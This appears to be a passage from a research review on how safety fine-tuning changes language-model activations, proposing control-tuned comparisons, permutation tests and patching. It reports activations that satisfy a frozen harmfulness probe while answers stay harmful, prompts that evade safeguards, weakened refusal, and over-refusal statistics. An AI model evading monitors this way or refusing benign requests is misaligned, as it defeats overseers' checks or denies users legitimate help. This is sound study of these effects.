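| Test | Request's last token: weakened, kept | Template's last token: weakened, kept |
|---|---|---|
| Original probe | 1.03, 1.01 | 0.38, 0.87 |
| Probe retrained on each version | 1.03, 1.02 | 0.67, 0.95 |
| Harmful and harmless requests of equal length | 1.02, 1.01 | 0.41, 0.87 |
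| Requests from other sources | 0.84, 0.94 | 0.46, 0.89 |
| Probe for request length, as a control | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.58, 0.72 |

At the end of the request, the original probe worked as well as before, including in a model that complied with 92% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, the separation shrank as the loss of refusal grew (rank correlation −0.87 across all versions). The control shows that fine-tuning disturbs this second position in general, but the harm probe tracked refusal much more closely than the length probe did.

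The probe's near-perfect scores at the request are partly due to where the prompts came from. On requests from other sources, the probe did worse even in the original models, separating them from ordinary requests with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.96, and it separated them less well after fine-tuning. The difference between the two positions remained on these requests.

This finding can be expressed as a change in shares of variance. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, harmfulness explains d′² / (d′² + 4) of the variance in the probe's score. If d′ was 6 in the original model, that is 90%. Retaining 0.38 of the separation lowers d′ to 2.28 and the share to 57%. The AUROC depends only on how the requests rank, and it stayed above 0.98 at this position in every version, so it barely reflected the change. Variance partitioning is therefore better than probe accuracy at detecting this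 change, at least along the probe's direction.

The test would also have given two different results for the same model, depending on which token the researcher treated as the end of the prompt. If the researcher had recorded activations at the request's last token, they would probably have concluded that the representation of harmfulness was intact, and premise 4 would then imply that only the outputs had changed. At the template's last token, a few tokens later, they would have found a large internal change. Both tokens are reasonable choices for the end of the prompt.

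At the template's last token, the harmful requests that a model went on to answer had moved further towards the harmless side than those it still refused. On a scale where harmless requests average 0 and harmful ones originally averaged 1, the answered requests were at 0.39 and the refused ones at 0.62. A partition by harmfulness counts this difference among harmful requests as unexplained variance, so a single share of variance would not show it.

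These results are only indirect evidence of how models acquire safety. Cao and colleagues cite work that found harmfulness readable in base models, before any safety training. If harmfulness is readable before that training and remains readable after refusal has faded, safety training may mainly connect existing information to a refusal. But the training could also strengthen that information, and that effect could outlast the refusals.

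### Two probes and a similarity ratio

*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in two Qwen2.5-Instruct models after training on worked reasoning problems. The rate of harmful answers on 300 harmful prompts rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in the 3-billion-parameter model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the 7-billion-parameter model. The effect did not appear in the other models tested or with the other dataset, so it depends on the combination of model and dataset.

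A probe that predicts whether a request is harmful still reached 0.98 accuracy in both models. The accuracy of a second probe, which predicts whether the model will refuse, fell at every layer to that of always guessing the more common outcome. Zhu and colleagues call this a failure of decision rather than of perception.

The description of a model that no longer acts on what it recognises is too strong, because the tuned models still gave no harmful answer to about three-quarters or more of the harmful prompts. A safer claim is that the second probe could no longer predict whether the model would refuse. One possible reason is that these models had learned to write out their reasoning before answering, so they may have made the decision later. Variance partitioning between prompt factors has no counterpart to this probe, because refusal is an outcome and not a property of the prompt.

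The researchers also compared how much harmful and harmless prompts were affected. Using CKA, the similarity measure that ignores rotation and uniform scaling, they calculated for each layer

ratio = (1 − CKA for harmful prompts) / (1 − CKA for harmless prompts)

where each CKA compares the model before and after training. A ratio above 1 means that training rearranged the harmful prompts more. It peaked at 2.27 in layer 23 of the smaller model's 36 layers, and ranged from 1.25 to 1.50 in layers 15 to 19 of the larger model's 28. In the larger model's last layers it fell below 1.

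This ratio and a harmfulness share respond to nearly opposite changes. CKA subtracts the mean of each prompt set, so if training moved the representations of all harmful prompts in the same direction by the same amount, both similarities would stay at 1, but the harmfulness share would change. If training shuffled those representations around their old mean, the ratio would rise, but the average effect of harmfulness would stay the same, and the change would appear only in the partition's interactions or unexplained part. The ratio is also unstable where both distances are close to zero, as in the early layers. In addition, the two prompt sets came from different collections.

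A further experiment shows why a peak in a layer-by-layer measure is not enough to locate a mechanism. The researchers repeated the reasoning training with a penalty for moving activations along a direction that separates refusal from compliance. In the larger model, penalizing the five peak layers kept harmful answers at 11.3%. In the smaller model, penalizing the seven peak layers failed because activations kept moving along that direction in later layers. Only a penalty on 14 layers brought the rate back to 10.0%. A variance share that peaks at one layer would need the same kind of test before it could be used to locate a mechanism.

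### Equal refusals, different histories

Two models can refuse equally often and still differ internally. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) produced such pairs from Qwen1.5 models of three sizes. One model in each pair received safety training directly, while the other was trained on harmful examples before receiving the same safety training. Both then gave almost no harmful answers on a standard benchmark.

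To compare the models internally, the researchers used a lens, a mathematical map from a middle-layer activation to the words it most strongly promotes. For 800 harmful prompts, they took the top 20 words at four points in each answer. A language model then judged whether each word expressed a harmful goal or a means to one, and it was not told which model the word came from.

The models with earlier harmful training had more such words on average at all three sizes. The largest average gap was in the 4-billion-parameter model, at 0.106 words per list, or about one extra word in every nine or ten lists. The gap in that model peaked at 0.255 near the middle of the network. These differences are small, though they come from three training runs at each size. Some of the gap may come from differences in the text, because each model processed its own answer, and two refusals can mention the danger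 in different words.

Models with equal refusal rates can still differ internally. Partitioning the variance separately for each model could easily miss such a difference. All the prompts were harmful, so harmfulness could not explain any of the variance, and any extra tendency towards harmful words that was the same for every prompt would be removed when the mean was subtracted. Only the part of that tendency that varied between types of harm could change a factor's share of the variance.

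### Splitting a tuned model's computation

A more direct approach is to measure what fine-tuning adds to the computation itself. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, start from the fact that each layer of a transformer adds its output to the activation it receives. They feed the tuned model's activation x into the same layer of both models and split the tuned layer's output exactly in two:

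pretraining part = base layer(x)
fine-tuning part = tuned layer(x) − base layer(x)

They add up each part over all layers at the last token and compare the sizes of the totals P and F:

TuCo = ‖F‖ / (‖P‖ + ‖F‖)

If P has size 9 and F has size 1, TuCo is 0.1. TuCo should be higher for text that resembles the fine-tuning data, and it was. It distinguished chat conversations from ordinary web text with an AUROC of at least 0.89 in eight of nine models and 0.63 in the ninth. In most of the models tested, TuCo was also lower for prompts that got past the model's safeguards than for prompts that did not.

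Comparing final activations can miss some of the effect of fine-tuning. Nuti and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B prompts containing more and more examples of refusals, followed by a harmless question. At first, the distance between the base and tuned models' final activations shrank relative to the activations' size, while TuCo rose. The base model had begun to refuse by imitating the examples, so the final activations became more alike even though the tuned layers were contributing more.

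The split is exact, but how it divides credit between pretraining and fine-tuning depends on a convention. If a tuned early layer adds a weak refusal signal and unchanged later layers amplify it, the amplification counts as pretraining, although it would not have happened without the tuning. If one tuned layer adds a vector and a later one subtracts it, the two contributions cancel in F, even if the layers in between used the vector.

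TuCo measures the size of the contribution, F, from all training after pretraining, but not what that contribution concerns. Variance partitioning ties variance to named factors but misses whatever is constant across prompts. A researcher could combine the two by partitioning the variance of F between harmfulness and topic. The mean of F would show the contribution that is constant across prompts, and the part due to harmfulness would show what fine-tuning added specifically for harmful requests.

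### Training the activations directly

Most safety training rewards good answers and does not directly target the activations. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes training that instead uses a probe's score on the activations as its only safety signal, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The two models in the harmfulness experiments did not reliably refuse at the start, so this work comes closer than the studies of weakened refusal to showing how models acquire safety behaviour.

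When the researchers froze the probe, the activations moved to the side that the probe classed as harmless and the training loss fell to zero, but the answers stayed harmful, scoring above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Harmful answers became much rarer when the researchers updated the probe after every step.

In the frozen case, the activations changed exactly as the training objective required, but the harmful behaviour persisted. This is the opposite of "only the outputs changed". A variance partition might have detected the change if the activations for harmful and harmless text had shifted by different amounts, and a researcher could then have mistaken it for a gain in safety.

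Even when the training succeeded, at most 1% of the selected models' answers to harmful prompts were explicit refusals. More often, the models wrote disrupted text or treated the request as innocent, for example by answering a question about making a bomb with a recipe for a "bomb" chicken dish. When the same method was used to train Qwen3-14B for honesty, its answers remained coherent. Its honesty score on a test that pressures models to contradict their own beliefs rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe.

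After training, new probes detected harmful text from the models' activations with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 before. The probes scored the harmfulness of answers, not requests, and both versions of each model were given the same answers. So this information remained about as detectable as before, even though the models' behaviour changed greatly. The harmfulness share could still have risen or fallen, because it also depends on the variance in every direction the probes did not use.

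## A comparison that isolates the effect of safety training

A variance partition within one safety-tuned model cannot show the effect of safety fine-tuning, because training does not vary within that model and so cannot explain any of the variance.

Comparing the tuned model with its base model measures the combined effect of the safety content and everything else in the fine-tuning. Isolating the effect of the safety content requires control tuning, which is fine-tuning of the same kind and amount without that content.

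### The training-by-prompt interaction

With safety-tuned and control-tuned copies of one base model, a researcher can test whether harmfulness affects the activations more in one group than in the other. This is an interaction between the training factor and the prompt factor, and it equals a difference between two differences:

D = (harmful mean − harmless mean in the safety-tuned model) − (harmful mean − harmless mean in the control-tuned model)

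Each mean is an average activation vector, so D is also a vector. Any change that control tuning and safety tuning produce equally cancels out in D, as does any effect that is the same for harmful and harmless requests.

Other studies already use this arithmetic. *Driving factors of auditory category learning success* (2025), which pools brain-imaging studies of people learning to categorise sounds, includes comparisons of the change in a trained condition with the change in an untrained one. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues apply the same subtraction to two prompt factors. They measured how much an instruction to continue in the same style increased harmful answers when the earlier bad advice came from the assistant, then subtracted the increase seen when the advice came from a software tool.

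The full design for safety fine-tuning would have five steps.

1. Start from one base model and train several safety-tuned and several control-tuned copies, with the same number of examples, training steps and settings.
2. Give every copy the same prompts, crossing harmfulness with topic as far as the topics allow.
3. Record activations before the model writes any answer, both at the end of the request and at the end of the chat template, since harmfulness can remain readable at one while it fades at the other.
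4. Estimate any directions and units on some topics in the base model, and measure the contrast on other topics.
5. Compute D at every layer and compare it across copies.

### What the control should contain

The meaning of D depends on what replaces the safety content. If the control replaces harmful requests and their refusals with ordinary requests and helpful answers, D would include the effects of reading harmful text, of learning to refuse, and of linking the two. A control trained to refuse questions about an arbitrary harmless topic, such as cooking, would remove from D the general effect of learning to refuse. A third control could use the same requests as the safety tuning but assign the refusals at random, which removes only the link between harm and refusal from the training data.

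*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) used comparable controls for a different skill, judging whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. Every copy of OLMo 2 7B, an open model, received the same 20,000 conversations. Some copies also received about 2,000 authorship judgments with correct labels, others the same judgments with random labels, and others an unrelated judgment about the same texts. On new news articles, the models' answers separated human from AI text with a d′ of 4.28 after correct labels, 0.13 after random labels and 0.04 after the unrelated task. The content of the labels therefore mattered far more than practice with the format.

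The random-label control was still useful because the copies without authorship judgments had not fully learned to answer with the two permitted words. Safety tuning presents the same problem, since a control that has never written a refusal differs from the safety-tuned model in vocabulary as well as in its response to harm.

The correct labels also improved judgments of textbook summaries, but they pushed judgments of short chat messages below chance (d′ of −0.58) because the features that mark AI writing differ between news and chats. Similarly, a contrast measured on one set of harmful requests might shrink or change sign on another.

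### A worked example

Suppose the researcher estimates the direction from harmless to harmful requests in the base model, and uses the standard deviation within each group of requests as the unit. The same direction and unit then apply to every copy. The average positions on held-out prompts might be:

| Model | Harmless requests | Harmful requests | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
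| Control-tuned | 0.2 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Safety-tuned | 1.0 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

The difference between harmful and harmless requests is 1.5 units larger in the safety-tuned model than in the base model. Control tuning alone raises it by 0.3, so the remaining 1.2 is attributable to the safety content. Without a control, a comparison of variance shares would have attributed the whole change to safety content. If the spread within each group stays at 1, harmfulness explains 50% of the variance along this direction in the base model, 57% after control tuning, and 75% after safety tuning.

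Harmless requests lie 0.8 units further along the direction in the safety-tuned model than in the control. D doesn't show this effect of safety tuning because the shift cancels, but it could make the model refuse harmless requests. Such over-refusal is common. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) found in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* that ordinary fine-tuning on a mixture of benign and safety data raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusals of harmless but alarming-sounding requests from 6.0% to 59.6%. A researcher should therefore report the shift for harmless requests next to D.

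The interaction can also explain a small share of the variance even when it is large in the activations' own units. Pooling equal numbers of activations from the two tuned models gives a crossed design with training and harmfulness as factors. Harmfulness explains 57% of the pooled variance, training 13%, and their interaction 2.4%, with the rest coming from variation within the groups. Yet safety content made the difference between harmful and harmless requests about 50% larger than in the control.

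Nguyen and colleagues divided each model's harmful-minus-harmless difference at each layer by the average length of that model's activations there, so the result can also rise if fine-tuning makes all the activations shorter.

Crediting 0.3 to further training and 1.2 to safety content assumes that the two effects add up. Xu, Sethi and colleagues (2025) provide some support for this in *Delta Activations*. They measured the shift caused by training by subtracting the base model's final activation from the tuned model's on five generic prompts and averaging the differences. For a model trained on mathematics and common-sense data together, the shift had a similarity of 0.65 to the sum of the shifts from training on each separately, compared with 0.58 and 0.48 to the separate shifts. Addition is thus only a rough approximation. If the effects don't add up, 1.2 is still the effect of using safety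 content instead of control content, but 0.3 is no longer the effect of further training within the safety-tuned model.

### Training runs are the units of replication

Testing more prompts gives a more precise estimate of how two particular copies differ, but it does not show whether another pair would differ in the same way. Fine-tuning depends on a random seed, which sets details such as the order of the examples, and the effect of the seed can be large. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained five copies for each combination of model and dataset. In the most extreme case, copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in their seed had harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82.

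The number of copies needed depends on how much the measure varies between runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three runs of the same fine-tuning scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. With that much noise, the paper estimates that detecting its largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs per condition, and an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. Some measures based on activations vary much less. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) fine-tuned Llama three times on each of two datasets and measured the change in social bias in the activations. The averages for the two datasets differed by 0.38, while the standard deviations across seeds were 0.013 and 0.024.

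A permutation test can check whether the contrast exceeds the variation between runs. Suppose the harmful-minus-harmless difference is 2.0, 2.2, 2.3, 2.4 and 2.6 in five control-tuned copies, and 3.1, 3.4, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.9 in five safety-tuned ones. If the type of training made no difference, any five of the ten values would be equally likely to come from the safety-tuned copies. Of the 252 ways to choose five, only the actual one puts the safety-tuned mean at least 1.2 above the control mean, so the one-sided p-value is 1/252, or about 0.004. With three copies of each kind, there are only 20 ways to choose, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.05 however large the effect.

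The permutation test should shuffle the labels of the training runs, because shuffling the prompts' harmful and harmless labels would only test whether a model distinguishes the two kinds of request, which even the base model probably does.

When runs come in pairs that share a seed, the test flips the sign of each pair's difference instead. In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou (2026) trained two base models in two ways with three seeds each. All six paired differences were positive, which would happen by chance one time in 64. The differences ranged from 2.1 to 9.5, so a single pair would have shown the direction of the effect but given little idea of its size.

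Noise inflates the squared length of the whole vector D, just as it inflates sums of squares. The correction Houghton and colleagues used, a dot product of two independent estimates, also works here if the estimates come from separate pairs of copies and different prompts. The dot product could be near zero even if every run changed the activations substantially, as long as each run changed them in a different direction, so the researcher should also report the individual lengths.

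### Comparing coordinates across models

The contrast relies on the coordinates that all copies inherit from their base model, so Zhou tested whether fine-tuning had rotated them. For five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, Zhou used half of the prompts to fit the rotation that best matched the two models' activations, then applied it to the other half. This correction changed the main result, an interaction measured in the models' output scores, from 1.609 to 1.615.

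Laubrock's results suggest that this may not hold at the end of the prompt. A probe trained on a base model worked almost as well on the post-trained version when applied to activations for the text being judged. At the last token of the prompt, the drop in d′ grew with depth, averaging 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network. A contrast measured along a fixed direction could therefore shrink at this token because the relevant direction had rotated, even if the two groups were as far apart as before.

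A researcher can check for rotation by also training a new probe on each copy. If the new probes separate the requests equally well in all copies but the fixed direction does not, the direction that separates them has rotated. Alternatively, the researcher can correct for rotation, but should fit the correction to neutral prompts, because one fitted to harmful requests could remove part of the effect under study. A fixed feature dictionary like Chopra's is another option.

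### Crossing several training choices

Safety fine-tuning often combines several choices, such as whether the model learns from written reasoning and whether it learns from preference pairs, which are pairs of better and worse answers. Nguyen and colleagues trained three base models with neither, with reasoning only, and with preference pairs only. They did not train a model with both, so their data cannot show whether the two choices strengthen or weaken each other.

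*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) shows that researchers can cross training choices in the same way as prompt factors. Sengupta pretrained small language models with each of five features either on or off: an attention gate (G), a different optimiser (M), extra normalisation (S), expert layers (E) and a hybrid attention design (H). The study covered 16 of the 32 possible combinations, each with two seeds.

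The repeated runs gave a standard deviation between runs of 0.0036, compared with about 0.020 from a standard estimate based on one seed. The lower figure made several smaller effects distinguishable from noise. Some effects depended on the other choices. For example, adding the attention gate to the plain model reduced the prediction error by 0.019, but the gate made almost no difference on average across the tested combinations.

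Running only 16 of the 32 possible configurations makes some effects impossible to separate, however many seeds are used. If each switch is coded as +1 or −1, the 16 chosen configurations are those in which all five codes multiply to +1. In each of them, the product of the codes for G and M equals the product for S, E and H. The data therefore give a single estimate that combines the interaction of G with M and the three-way interaction of S, E and H, a problem known as aliasing. Interpreting this estimate as the interaction of G with M requires assuming that the three-way interaction is negligible.

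Aliasing would be worse in a smaller study of safety fine-tuning. Suppose a researcher studies three switches (safety content, written reasoning and preference pairs) but trains only the four combinations whose codes multiply to +1. The researcher could not then separate the effect of safety content on the harmful-minus-harmless difference from the interaction between written reasoning and preference pairs. With only three switches, it is safer to train all eight combinations.

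### Testing whether later layers use the difference

Even if a contrast appears in every training run, the model may not use it. For example, latent reasoning models carry out intermediate steps as vectors instead of written words, and earlier researchers had interpreted a pattern in some of these vectors as a search through several possible paths at once. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, found the same pattern in a control model that lacked the feedback loop supposed to produce it. Removing the vectors from the original model barely changed its accuracy on the search task (98.0% to 97.8%), although it reduced accuracy on arithmetic from 35.7% to 7.7%. Aswal and colleagues conclude that readable content or static structure cannot establish a mechanism without matched controls and causal tests.

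One such test is activation patching, in which the researcher gives both models the same harmful request, replaces the control-tuned model's activations at one layer with those of the safety-tuned model, and lets the remaining layers run. If the control-tuned model becomes more likely to refuse, the inserted activations contain something its later layers can use to produce a refusal. The reverse replacement tests whether the safety-tuned model stops refusing. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) patched activations in both directions between a base model and a preference-tuned one. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) patched them between pairs of adapters, one that made a model safer and one that made it riskier.

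Zhou's method separates changes in the early layers from changes in the late ones by running all four combinations of early and late layers from a base model and its tuned version. It then measures how much the tuned late layers raise the score of the tuned model's preferred word. In a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on mathematics, the tuned late layers raised the score by 3.43 when they followed the base model's early layers and by 3.28 when they followed the tuned ones. They worked about equally well with either. Across the five instruction-tuned models, the increases were 0.76 and 2.44, so most of the late layers' effect depended on changes in the earlier ones.

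For safety fine-tuning, the score could be that of a refusal word minus that of a helpful word, and the early and late layers could each come from either the control-tuned or the safety-tuned model. If the safety-tuned late layers increased refusals of harmful requests even when combined with control-tuned early layers, they would have learned to use information that those early layers already provided. Testing harmless requests too would show whether the late layers had just become more likely to refuse everything.

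Adding a vector tests one direction at a time. In the worked example, the researcher could add 1.2 units to the control-tuned model's activations for harmful requests and check whether refusals approach the level of the safety-tuned model, then subtract 1.2 units from the safety-tuned model's activations. Random vectors of the same length would serve as a control. Nguyen and colleagues' results show why the size of a contrast is a poor substitute for this test. In the Gemma-2-9B model trained with reasoning, the layers with the largest harmful-minus-harmless difference were mostly not those where patching had the largest effect. Adding the refusal direction reduced successful attacks by 18.8 percentage points in the layers with the largest difference and by 5.8 in the layers where patching had the largest effect, so patching and adding the direction also ranked the layers differently.

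Interventions can also give misleading results. When Nguyen and colleagues added the same kind of vector to Llama-3.1-8B, the model's accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell from 35.5% to zero in one version, so any change in its refusals could reflect general damage. Some of Laubrock's hybrids of base and tuned layers performed outside the range between the two original models. Aswal and colleagues note that a model may have several routes to the same answer, so removing one may have no effect even if the model normally uses it.

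### Matching results to the four claims

The patterns in the table compare safety-tuned with control-tuned copies, and assume that they recur across training runs.

| Result | Claim it supports | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| D differs from zero | The arrangement changed | The difference reflects a planned refusal, or later layers ignore it |
| New probes separate matched requests better | The readable information changed | The probes detect the coming refusal |
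| Safety-tuned late layers increase refusals of harmful requests even with control-tuned activations | Later layers use the information differently | The hybrid model behaves abnormally |
| Final activations match, but first-word probabilities differ | Only the words changed | The measurement missed a small difference in the activations |

Several patterns can occur together. For example, Laubrock found that probes in two base models perfectly distinguished true from false negated statements, but the models made little or no correct use of this information in their answers. Fine-tuning largely repaired the answers, while probe accuracy stayed at its maximum. Patching showed that in one of the models, the activations for the statement itself carried up to 82% of the repair at one layer, although the probe and answer results alone suggest a change in how later layers use the information.

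The last row requires activations from the end of the network. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) describes a modified model that no longer behaved safely, although harmful and benign content remained 5.4 standard deviations apart in its middle layers. The modification could have affected the last block of layers, the output matrix or the use of refusal words, and activations from the middle layers are not enough to determine which.

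### What researchers have carried out

The individual parts of the design exist, but no study in the next table combines them.

| Study | Safety content | Matched control tuning | Training runs per condition | Harmful and harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Yes | No | One per base model | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues | Yes | No | Three per model size | Harmful only |
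| Laubrock | No | Yes | Three | No |
| Zhou | No | Yes | Three per base model | Not the factor under study |

Zhou's experiment is the closest in structure to the proposed comparison. Both groups of models learned to give identical answers in four formats, but one group received the format instructions in ordinary language and the other in invented codes. Zhou also checked that the two kinds of training had changed the weights by similar amounts. Yang and colleagues compared pairs of equally safe models and found that those with earlier harmful training became unsafe faster when trained on harmful data again. The proposed comparison's result could therefore depend on the base model's training history, so it would need repeating with other base models.

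*When Thinking Backfires* (2025) recorded activations on safety and mathematics prompts before and after fine-tuning, which gives the four conditions needed to test for an interaction between fine-tuning and prompt type. However, the fine-tuning taught mathematical reasoning, and the two sets of prompts differed in topic as well as harmfulness.

Nguyen and colleagues' experiment would be the easiest to extend because their code and models are public. Their ordinary fine-tuning used 16,000 benign examples and 4,000 safety examples. Replacing the safety examples with more benign ones would provide the missing control, and repeating both kinds of training with at least four seeds would make a permutation test informative.
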